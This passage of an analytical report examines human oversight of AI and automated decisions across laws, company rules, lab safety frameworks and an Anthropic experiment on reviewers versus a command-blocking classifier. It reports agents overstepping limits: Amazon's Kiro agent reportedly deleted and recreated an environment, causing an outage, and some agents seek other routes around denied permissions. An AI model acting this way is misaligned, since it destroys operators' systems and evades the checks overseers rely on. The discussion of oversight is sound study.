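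The duty on automation bias is also modest. A provider might satisfy it with a warning in the manual and a line of text beside each score. A reviewer can be aware of the bias and still show it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias that lie in the design and context of the work. They also question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias rather than regulate the bias itself.

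Article 14 does require approval in advance for one kind of output, the identification of a person by a remote biometric system, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks make a shared mistake less likely. Article 12 of the Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. A false match can lead to arrest or deportation in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but the two-person rule doesn't apply in these fields if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

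Of the five conditions for a real approval set out earlier, these laws cover competence, information and the power to refuse reasonably well. They mostly leave out time, though the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include it, since the article doesn't define "support". They also don't protect Marsh if her manager marks her down for rejecting the tool's recommendations. Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, does include this kind of protection. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery services, and member states had to implement it by 2 December 2026. The people who oversee those companies' automated systems must have the authority to override decisions and protection from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing their job.

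### What counts as a real review

Under Colorado's definition, a designated reviewer with the right authority must meet four further requirements. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, which for Marsh means applications and work samples as well as the tool's account of them. She must be trained to conduct the review, and she must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. Marsh needs to know, for example, if the developer built the tool to assess sales staff or if a gap in employment lowers the score. The developer need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets, but it must give the retailer instructions for human review where applicable.

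The third requirement is the hardest to apply. If Marsh agrees with the tool about 95% of applicants, she may be deferring to it, or the tool may be right about 95% of them. Neither her rate of agreement nor a count of her overrides can show which is true.

This review also comes late. An applicant has a right to request it only after a covered tool has materially influenced a decision against her, and the retailer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the attorney general's rules, adopted in November 2026, the retailer must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review, without help from AI, within 45. By then someone else may have the job. Reviews on request also miss errors that nobody complains about, including those where the tool overrated a weak candidate.

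The UK data protection regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), advises that for human involvement to be meaningful, it must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the decision can still be changed. The human should be able to influence the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system's logic and risks, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* takes the same view of hiring managers who help to configure a scoring model. A review that occurs only when a customer challenges the result doesn't count either, as in the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically.

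The ICO also rejects spot checks, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. The same problem arises with ranked lists. If Marsh carefully reads the top 20 of 200 applications and never opens the rest, the tool has in effect rejected 180 people by itself, and the retailer would have to give them the Article 22C safeguards. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 200 would take her 50 hours.

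Unlike the expected-value calculation, the UK test makes no allowance for tools that rarely err, so a wrongly rejected applicant has the same claim to safeguards whether the tool errs once in ten cases or once in a thousand. The retailer can still avoid spending the 50 hours if it accepts that the decisions are automated, tells applicants so and lets them contest the result. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux calls human intervention "constitutive" when it is part of making a decision and "corrective" when it comes afterwards. UK law now lets organisations choose between the two for most decisions that don't involve sensitive data.

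According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business covered by California's rules must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job and don't discriminate unlawfully.

### Who has to prove that the review was real

A company can easily claim that a human made the decision, and an applicant can hardly disprove it. Colorado's attorney general, who writes the rules under the Act and is its only enforcer, has therefore put the burden of proof on the company. Under the rules adopted on 19 November, quoted by the recruiting specialist Matt Staney in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a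 person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. Marsh triggers the presumption just by looking at an applicant's score before deciding.

The retailer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what Marsh did and the conditions she worked in. The rules list several kinds:

- she independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
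- she had the authority to conduct her own review;
- she had expertise in the subject;
- the decision was not consistent with the output.

One example in the rules resembles Marsh's position. A hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

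A successful rebuttal shows that the tool did not materially influence this decision, so the Act's duties to notify the applicant, explain the outcome and offer a review don't apply. It doesn't prove that the decision was fair or correct, or that it met the separate definition of meaningful human review.

Businesses contested the wording of the presumption. The attorney general's draft of August 2026 offered two standards for rebutting it, and Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, judged the second easier for companies to satisfy. The October draft adopted that second standard. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, but objected to the draft making consistency between the output and the outcome part of the trigger for the presumption. Crenshaw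 argued that a trained reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds would fall under the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage companies from paying for human review.

Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, whether or not the reviewer agrees with it. Crenshaw's objection still has some force, because disagreeing with the tool remains one way to rebut the presumption. If the tool is nearly always right, a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with it, and her employer will have to prove her care by other means. A company might even welcome a few needless overrides as evidence for its files. But if the presumption did not apply when the reviewer agreed with the tool's score, it would exempt the cases in which she may have rubber-stamped the tool's choice. Beyond that, the rule mainly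 requires records, which the retailer can create at modest cost by having Marsh note what she read and why she decided as she did.

A more serious limitation is that the evidence covers Marsh's working conditions, not her performance. A log might show that she spent 15 minutes on each applicant, read the work samples and was free to disagree, but it would not show what share of the errors she caught.

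Other laws are less specific about proof. The UK GDPR requires organisations in general to be able to demonstrate compliance, and the ICO advises them to record how the human was involved in each decision. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Except for biometric matches, those logs don't have to show who reviewed an output, let alone how. In Colorado, deployers must keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

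In early December 2026, Staney described Colorado's rules as adopted but not final, with enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reported that enforcement was suspended, but noted that xAI had filed its suit in April against the predecessor law. KPA, a compliance company, reports that a court order blocked that law on 27 April, before the legislature replaced it, and believes the new Act superseded the order's immediate practical effect. The retailer would therefore be unwise to treat the hold as a lasting exemption. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general also promised, in a letter with the October draft, to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but that promise isn't binding.

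### Who pays when the review fails

In all four places the main penalties fall on organisations, so the retailer, not Marsh, would be penalised for a sham review. Under the AI Act, fines for breaching the duties of providers or deployers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK GDPR's maximum is £17.5 million or 4%. Colorado treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Its attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Colorado's Act gives applicants no new right to sue.

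Applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing Colorado law. If they do, the Act divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share in the violation, and it voids contract terms that shift either party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Neither using an AI tool nor complying with the Act is a defence, so the retailer can't defend against a discrimination claim merely by showing that Marsh reviewed the tool's output in the approved manner.

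Fining the retailer instead of the reviewer avoids the needless rejections that personal fines encourage. But the laws don't stop the retailer from paying the fine and then dismissing Marsh, even if it gave her only one afternoon to review 200 applications.

UK financial regulation avoids this problem by holding a more powerful person accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, senior managers of banks, insurers and other financial firms each have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament first legislated to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulators. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, decided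 against new rules specific to AI, saying that existing rules, including these, already applied. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' approach as "wait and see" and called for guidance on who should answer for harm caused by AI.

Overall accountability has a clear advantage because it falls on the person who sets the conditions for review. The executive in charge of lending decides how many analysts to hire, how many cases each must review and whether their bonuses depend on speed. The analyst who approves a loan decision controls none of this. An executive whose career is at risk has reason to find out whether the reviews work.

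Overall accountability, however, doesn't require anybody to look at a particular decision. A customer whom a bank's system wrongly refuses gains little from knowing that an executive is responsible for lending, and the executive may conclude that reasonable steps include very little human review. Proof is also difficult, because a regulator has to connect one manager's choices to a failure that may involve a supplier's model and several departments. The two approaches are compatible, and a UK bank is subject to both. Its senior managers answer for the system as a whole, and the UK GDPR lets a customer contest a solely automated refusal.

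### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that laws should rely on human reviewers at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green's two objections concern what people can do and what the policies lead governments to do.

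The first objection is that people mostly can't do the task. Green cites research in which people struggled to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, deferred to bad recommendations and overrode good ones. Requiring meaningful oversight doesn't help if nobody knows how to make it meaningful. The second objection, which follows from the first, is that a human reviewer makes a government agency's use of a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable without correcting the flaws. The agency and the software vendor can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, although they, not the reviewer, chose the algorithm.

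In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and that the score did not determine the sentence. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disregard the score. But the vendor kept its method secret, so neither the defendant nor the judge could inspect it, and a judge who can't see how a score was produced has little basis for deciding when to disregard it.

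Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had been able to review that justification and a democratically accountable body had approved it. This would shift the burden from the reviewer, who now has to catch the algorithm's errors, to the agency, which would have to show in advance that the reviewer can catch them.

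Defenders of mandates can accept much of the evidence against human reviewers and still reject the conclusion that mandates are useless. Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and argues for institutions designed on the assumption that they will fail, much as democracies divide power and hold regular elections because officials may not be trustworthy. If a reviewer performs badly with no training, no information and three minutes per case, a law requiring better conditions could still help. Companies and governments might also use the tools with or without a mandate, and without one the applicant would face the same flawed score with nobody able to set it aside.

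The strongest reply to the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems is in the laws themselves. Article 14 of the AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard, particularly for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data quality and accuracy. Having a human overseer doesn't excuse a provider's inaccurate system or let a deployer escape the high-risk class. Similarly, Colorado doesn't treat compliance as a defence to discrimination claims.

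This reply is weaker for the UK and California, where having a human reviewer releases the company from obligations. There, the retailer can use a tool whose accuracy nobody has established, have Marsh consider each applicant conscientiously, and owe the applicants none of the safeguards for automated decisions. Green's objection is strongest here, because the law removes protections on the assumption that Marsh's review replaces them. Colorado's presumption weakens the objection by making the company produce evidence, but that evidence is still about Marsh's time, authority and reading.

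None of the four tests requires a company to show that its reviewers catch errors. A regulator could add that requirement without adopting Green's whole scheme. To claim an exemption based on human involvement, a company would first have to plant scoring errors in its reviewers' normal work and report how many they corrected. If they corrected almost none, the company could not claim that a person was really deciding.

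## Rules that companies, AI laboratories and research communities set for themselves

Helen Marsh's authority over the database script comes from a company rule, which the company can rewrite or drop without announcing it. Rules like this can be more exact about who approves what than legislation is, because the people who write them know the work. They can also be hard for outsiders to verify. In March 2026, for example, Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether one such rule existed.

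### The Amazon outages and the disputed sign-off

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS use to track their spending, failed in one region. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make. The agent had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

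Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step and a badly set permission can let it through. Neither account establishes whether anyone knew about the deletion in advance and agreed to it. Amazon's remedies included a human check, "mandatory peer review for production access", though The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

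The March outages hit Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that on 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, partly because of its AI assistant Q. It also reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March, after someone deployed a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, the larger outage doesn't show how well approvers spot bad changes, because this change bypassed them.

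The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's site infrastructure, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. Amazon denied it in a public correction and, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, in a reply to Fortune.

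| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool; none involved AI-written code |
| Must senior engineers sign off juniors' AI-assisted changes? | Yes | No |
| Did Amazon add other approvals? | Yes, on about 335 critical systems for 90 days | It introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

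Nobody disputes that the outages happened, or that in one of them an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but the two sides disagree about the cause. Amazon called it "unrelated to AI" and faulted its own systems for letting a user's error spread. The newsletter Last Week in AWS scorned the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives an engineer bad advice. Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the meeting document before the meeting took place.

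The third row of the table may explain the second. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes stricter reviews, extra approvals and more documentation for changes to the systems that handle ordering and payment. NDTV reports that each change needs two reviewers. If these rules covered every change to a critical system, whether or not AI helped write it, Amazon could truthfully deny having a rule about AI while requiring more human approval of AI-assisted code. Alternatively, Treadwell may have announced a rule that the company then narrowed or dropped. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

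A rule based on which system a change affects is probably better than one based on whether AI was used. It is easy to verify whether a change touches the payment system, but an engineer can avoid an "AI-assisted" label by not mentioning the assistant. The label is also vague. The engineer who trusted the wiki advice may have typed every command personally, and it is unclear whether that work would count as AI-assisted.

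Whether the sign-off rule existed matters most to the senior engineers. If it did, they could refuse to approve a colleague's work and would be accountable for what they approved. If it didn't, a senior engineer who held up a colleague's work in March had no rule to cite. In either case they needed time to review the work, and the Financial Times had earlier reported engineers' complaints that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

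### Amazon's October guidance

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a broader statement of what it expects from engineers, along with a revised description of the software engineer's job. Terkowitz (2026) introduces the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Amazon chose not to define good AI practice because it expected a definition to look outdated within a year. It based the role instead on an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team. It thinks engineers are best judged by long-term outcomes, so an engineer whose code fails can't blame the tool.

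Amazon's memo offers some protection to an engineer who decides against using AI, though it names no approver and gives nobody a veto. According to the memo, quoted in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), work that doesn't benefit from current tools is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document why and tell a manager. Tokenmaxxing means running up AI use for its own sake. Some employees had set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard, which Amazon has since shut down.

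Other parts of Amazon's memo, however, could discourage careful review. The memo calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", yet it finds that measures of AI use track the results that matter and considers them appropriate for engineers to use when thinking about their careers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and that the memo leaves open whether the measures count in formal performance reviews. If they do, an engineer who spends an afternoon on one suspicious change will look less productive than a colleague who approved twelve. Outcomes would eventually correct the comparison, but the memo acknowledges that they arrive late and are hard to isolate.

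### The Linux kernel

Thousands of developers, many employed by competing companies, write the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Because no single employer could discipline them all, the project relies on signatures. Every proposed change carries a "Signed-off-by" line in which a named person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she wrote the change or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence.

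The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The policy shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

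The certificate covers only the right to submit code, so a developer can truthfully sign it for code that doesn't work. The policy and the Linux kernel's wider rules on machine-generated material, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, require developers to know what their code does. Submitters must understand their entire submission and be able to defend it. If they can't, the kernel's rules allow maintainers, the people in charge of each part of the code, to reject the work without detailed review. Maintainers can also question a submitter until they are satisfied that she understands how her code works.

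This questioning tests whether a person understood the work, which Colorado's evidence rules don't do. A log of Marsh's reading time can't show whether she followed what she read, but her answers to three questions about the father and son with the same name might. However, the questioning takes the maintainer's time, and a submitter could have an AI draft her answers.

The submitter is responsible for the code, but the maintainer has the authority to decide whether it goes into the kernel. The maintainer also adds a signature when passing the change up the chain. This arrangement is still tolerable for the submitter, because she can always decline to submit.

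The policy also moves work from maintainers to submitters. An assistant that looks for bugs must try to write a program that triggers any non-trivial bug it finds, then write a fix, build it and check that it works. It must disclose whatever it couldn't test, because maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Osmonbekov reports a similar complaint from Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

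Finally, the assistant must leave the result with the human reporter and "never send anything itself". This rule is only an instruction, so an agent with access to the reporter's email account could break it, just as the retailer's agent could if it held the database password.

In September 2026 the Linux kernel policy also called for an "Assisted-by" line to record that an AI had helped. By November the official page no longer included this requirement, although the general guidelines had called for contributors to be open about where their material came from. While both lines were in use, they recorded separately what had helped to produce the code and who would answer for it, whereas academic authorship combines the two.

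### Who vouches for a paper

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, lists four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically review the text, approved the final version for publication, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 the committee has also advised journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors are responsible for any material that an AI helped to produce, and should disclose that they used it.

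The third condition gives every author a veto. On a paper with ten authors, any of them can refuse approval, but each can also assume that somebody else checked the statistics. Some journals therefore ask for one or more authors to act as guarantors, who take responsibility for the integrity of the whole work. A single guarantor comes closest to a named approver, though the journal's editor still decides whether to publish.

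In 2026, mathematicians argued over how to credit proofs written by AI. Quanta Magazine, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), reported that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI publishes papers with AI-written proofs under the company's name, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

A company that signs a paper can correct it and suffer embarrassment if the proof is wrong, but its signature doesn't identify anyone who has understood the argument. Claude may be able to answer detailed questions about the proof, but it has no career or standing to lose. Requiring a human author is also a problem if no human found the proof or can follow it, because her name would misrepresent who did the work and falsely imply that she had checked it.

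Journals would ease much of the dispute if they separated credit from responsibility, as the kernel's two lines did. A paper could record that a model found the proof and name a mathematician who answers for the statement, the checking and the claims of novelty. She would need to be free to withhold the paper, and readers would need to know which parts she had examined. People who object to giving a machine any credit would still be dissatisfied, but readers would know whom to ask about an error.

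### What a proof checker leaves to a person

A formal proof checker such as Lean makes that kind of vouching more realistic. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language. A small program at the core of the checker then tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic, and the checker rejects the proof if any step fails. A reviewer can accept the result without trusting the proof's author or reading thousands of lines of proof.

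She does have to read the statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone formalises it but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd", the theorem becomes trivial, since any even number is one plus an odd number. The checker will accept a correct proof of that theorem, but it won't be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Real mistakes are subtler. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a formula that looks ordinary can mean something its author never intended.

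The reviewer should also confirm that the proof relies on no extra axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Software can list both for her. People still have to judge whether the theorem is new, whether it matters, whether the paper credits earlier work, and whether anyone has learned why the theorem is true.

In terms of the earlier formula, the checker reduces the effort a review takes and raises the catch rate for errors in the reasoning, but it doesn't help catch errors in the statement being proved. The same would be true if Marsh had a tool that could prove things about scripts. It might prove that the agent's script merges only records with the same name and address, but the father and son, who share both, would still become one customer. Her time would be better spent checking the one-line rule than the code.

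### Who decides at the AI laboratories

At an AI laboratory, a person may have to approve a whole model. This decision comes up a few times a year instead of dozens of times a day, and specialists prepare the evidence, so the people who make it should have the time that most reviewers lack. The leading companies describe their procedures in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

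| Framework | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board, which can reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process | Test results and safeguards for major releases |
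| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate veto at this step; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive a decision to proceed before it takes effect | Key findings from its capability and safeguard reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Information to governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

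The companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic, for example, issued a version in early 2026 that emphasized regular public risk reports more than before.

Under the 2025 versions of these rules, an outsider could identify the individuals responsible for a release at OpenAI or Anthropic, but only the committees that might have been responsible at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an unusual post because it gives a share of the decision to someone whose job is to apply the policy. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's advisory group, which can only make recommendations.

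These approvers meet most of the conditions for a real approval. They can consult expert staff, see the test results, take weeks to decide and stop a release. But they have a conflict of interest. Wrongly blocking a model could lose the company months of revenue and a lead over competitors, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. An executive who considers only the company's losses will release models that someone considering everyone's losses would hold back.

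A board that can reverse the decision helps only if it learns enough in time. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to share its decision and the supporting reports with the board before going ahead, which gave directors a chance to object. OpenAI's board can call for any information it needs and order a different course. But directors also have duties to the company, and they rely heavily on reports that its employees write. Outsiders can notice a weak argument in a published summary, but usually after the release.

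The companies can also change their own rules. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. This procedure is more demanding than letting an executive change the rules by memo, but a company under commercial pressure can still use it to relax a limit shortly before reaching it.

### Microsoft's draft code for its models

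In September 2026 Microsoft drafted a code of conduct for AI models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

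If training succeeded, an agent that Marsh had forbidden to delete records would report that it couldn't finish, instead of looking for another way to remove them. The draft can't provide a supervisor, though, and a model that always accepts shutdown can still wreck a database if nobody is watching, or if the person watching doesn't recognise the problem until the script has finished. Training an agent is also less reliable than withholding the password from it, so a company would want to do both.

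### Brandwine's objection

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, thinks companies expect too much of human approvers. He told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people are "not terribly consistent", and that someone who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an adequate one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

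Brandwine explains this by the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. New staff in an emergency department jump at every alarm, but after enough false alarms they stop responding, and eventually one of the alarms is real. An engineer who approves hundreds of harmless actions learns to stop checking in the same way. If an agent errs in one script out of 500 on average, Marsh could approve a day's 300 scripts unread and, more often than not, nothing would go wrong.

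The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows those further for each task. Brandwine told Lyons that if an agent writes a script that causes an outage, "that's still my responsibility", a remark quoted in CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026). The named person is accountable for having deployed the agent, whether or not she approved the action.

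Other companies have moved in this direction. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes AI-led cyber defence that humans oversee, and Anthropic has moved its coding tool away from asking for approval of each action. IBM has called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, and warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". All of these companies sell AI products or services, and customers will buy more of them if agents don't have to wait for people. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence, but Brandwine's case in the interview relies on analogy and experience and includes no measured catch rates.

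The argument is still strong against requiring human approval for everything, but much weaker against requiring it for a few things. Brandwine accepts this, saying human approval should be used "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". Suppose nine of the 300 scripts the retailer's agent submits each day could do irreversible damage. At 15 minutes each, Marsh would need two and a quarter hours to review those nine, compared with 75 hours for all 300. She would also be less likely to start assuming that clicking "approve" is harmless.

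The best answer to Brandwine starts with the fact that an inconsistent safeguard can still be worth having behind another one. If permissions and automatic checks stop 80% of harmful scripts and Marsh catches 60% of the rest, together they stop 92%. If the rest are mostly subtle errors, of which she catches 15%, the total is 83%. Whether those extra three points justify her time depends on the harm, and they may if it is an irreversible deletion. Accountability after the event can't replace these safeguards, because using the log to identify whoever deployed the agent that erased the customer records won't restore the records.

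Automatic limits also fail. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on a destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another route when told they lack permission. Brandwine reports "dramatically better results" from explaining why the action is forbidden, but this does not guarantee compliance. Amazon's own conduct supports keeping some approvals. After the December outage, which followed an agent's changes, the company added human peer review, and its reported response in March was to assign two reviewers to each change to its most critical systems.

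Someone still has to decide which nine scripts Marsh sees. A rule that sends her every bulk deletion would catch an agent trying to wipe the database, but it might miss a routine merge of duplicates, which deletes one record at a time and looks harmless unless somebody notices that the dates of birth don't match.

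## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Brandwine claimed, without offering measurements, that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions soon do it badly. An experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some measurements. Claude Code can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company is replacing most of these requests with a classifier, an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

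### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

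The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline fits Brandwine's account, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining overlap counts can be calculated by subtraction.

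| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that already had the classifier would therefore have gained very little by adding the testers. The total caught rises from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous in ordinary use, then at the same rates people would have to judge about 175,000 commands to stop one that the classifier had let through. At ten seconds a command, that is nearly 490 hours of work.

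The six catches are also fewer than expected from the testers' overall record. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of its 116 misses, or about 16. They caught only 5%, compared with almost 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. If each tester's result were independent of the others, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. But several testers may have seen the same command, so one or two deceptive commands could account for much of the pattern.

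Even with independence, the testers would have made sixteen extra catches instead of six, raising the total only to 90.5%, because they missed most dangerous commands.

### What the testers did not have at stake

The testers didn't own the code, weren't responsible for the result, and worked in a test environment that held nothing anyone would miss, so some may have recognised a dangerous command and approved it anyway. The prompts also interrupted other work they had agreed to do. Helen Marsh knows what the retailer's database contains, will have to explain any damage, and has reviewing scripts as her main task. The experiment doesn't test a named expert with something at stake, so its 13.6% is a poor estimate of her catch rate.

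Anthropic also sells the tool, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The announcement gives no figure for how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

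The result is stronger evidence about routine permission prompts. People who answer these prompts have often delegated the work to do something else, and they see dozens of requests in a session. Expertise might help, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that a competent person would still be alert at the fiftieth prompt.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Medical experiments put experts in the reviewer's role, but their situation differs from Marsh's. No patient depends on their answers, and the doctors usually make their own diagnoses with the AI's advice in front of them, rather than approving or rejecting finished work.

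In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 MRI scans for tears in the anterior cruciate ligament, which helps to stabilise the knee. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart. They saw the AI's diagnosis and a confidence rating in only one round, and the researchers randomised which round came first. Average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

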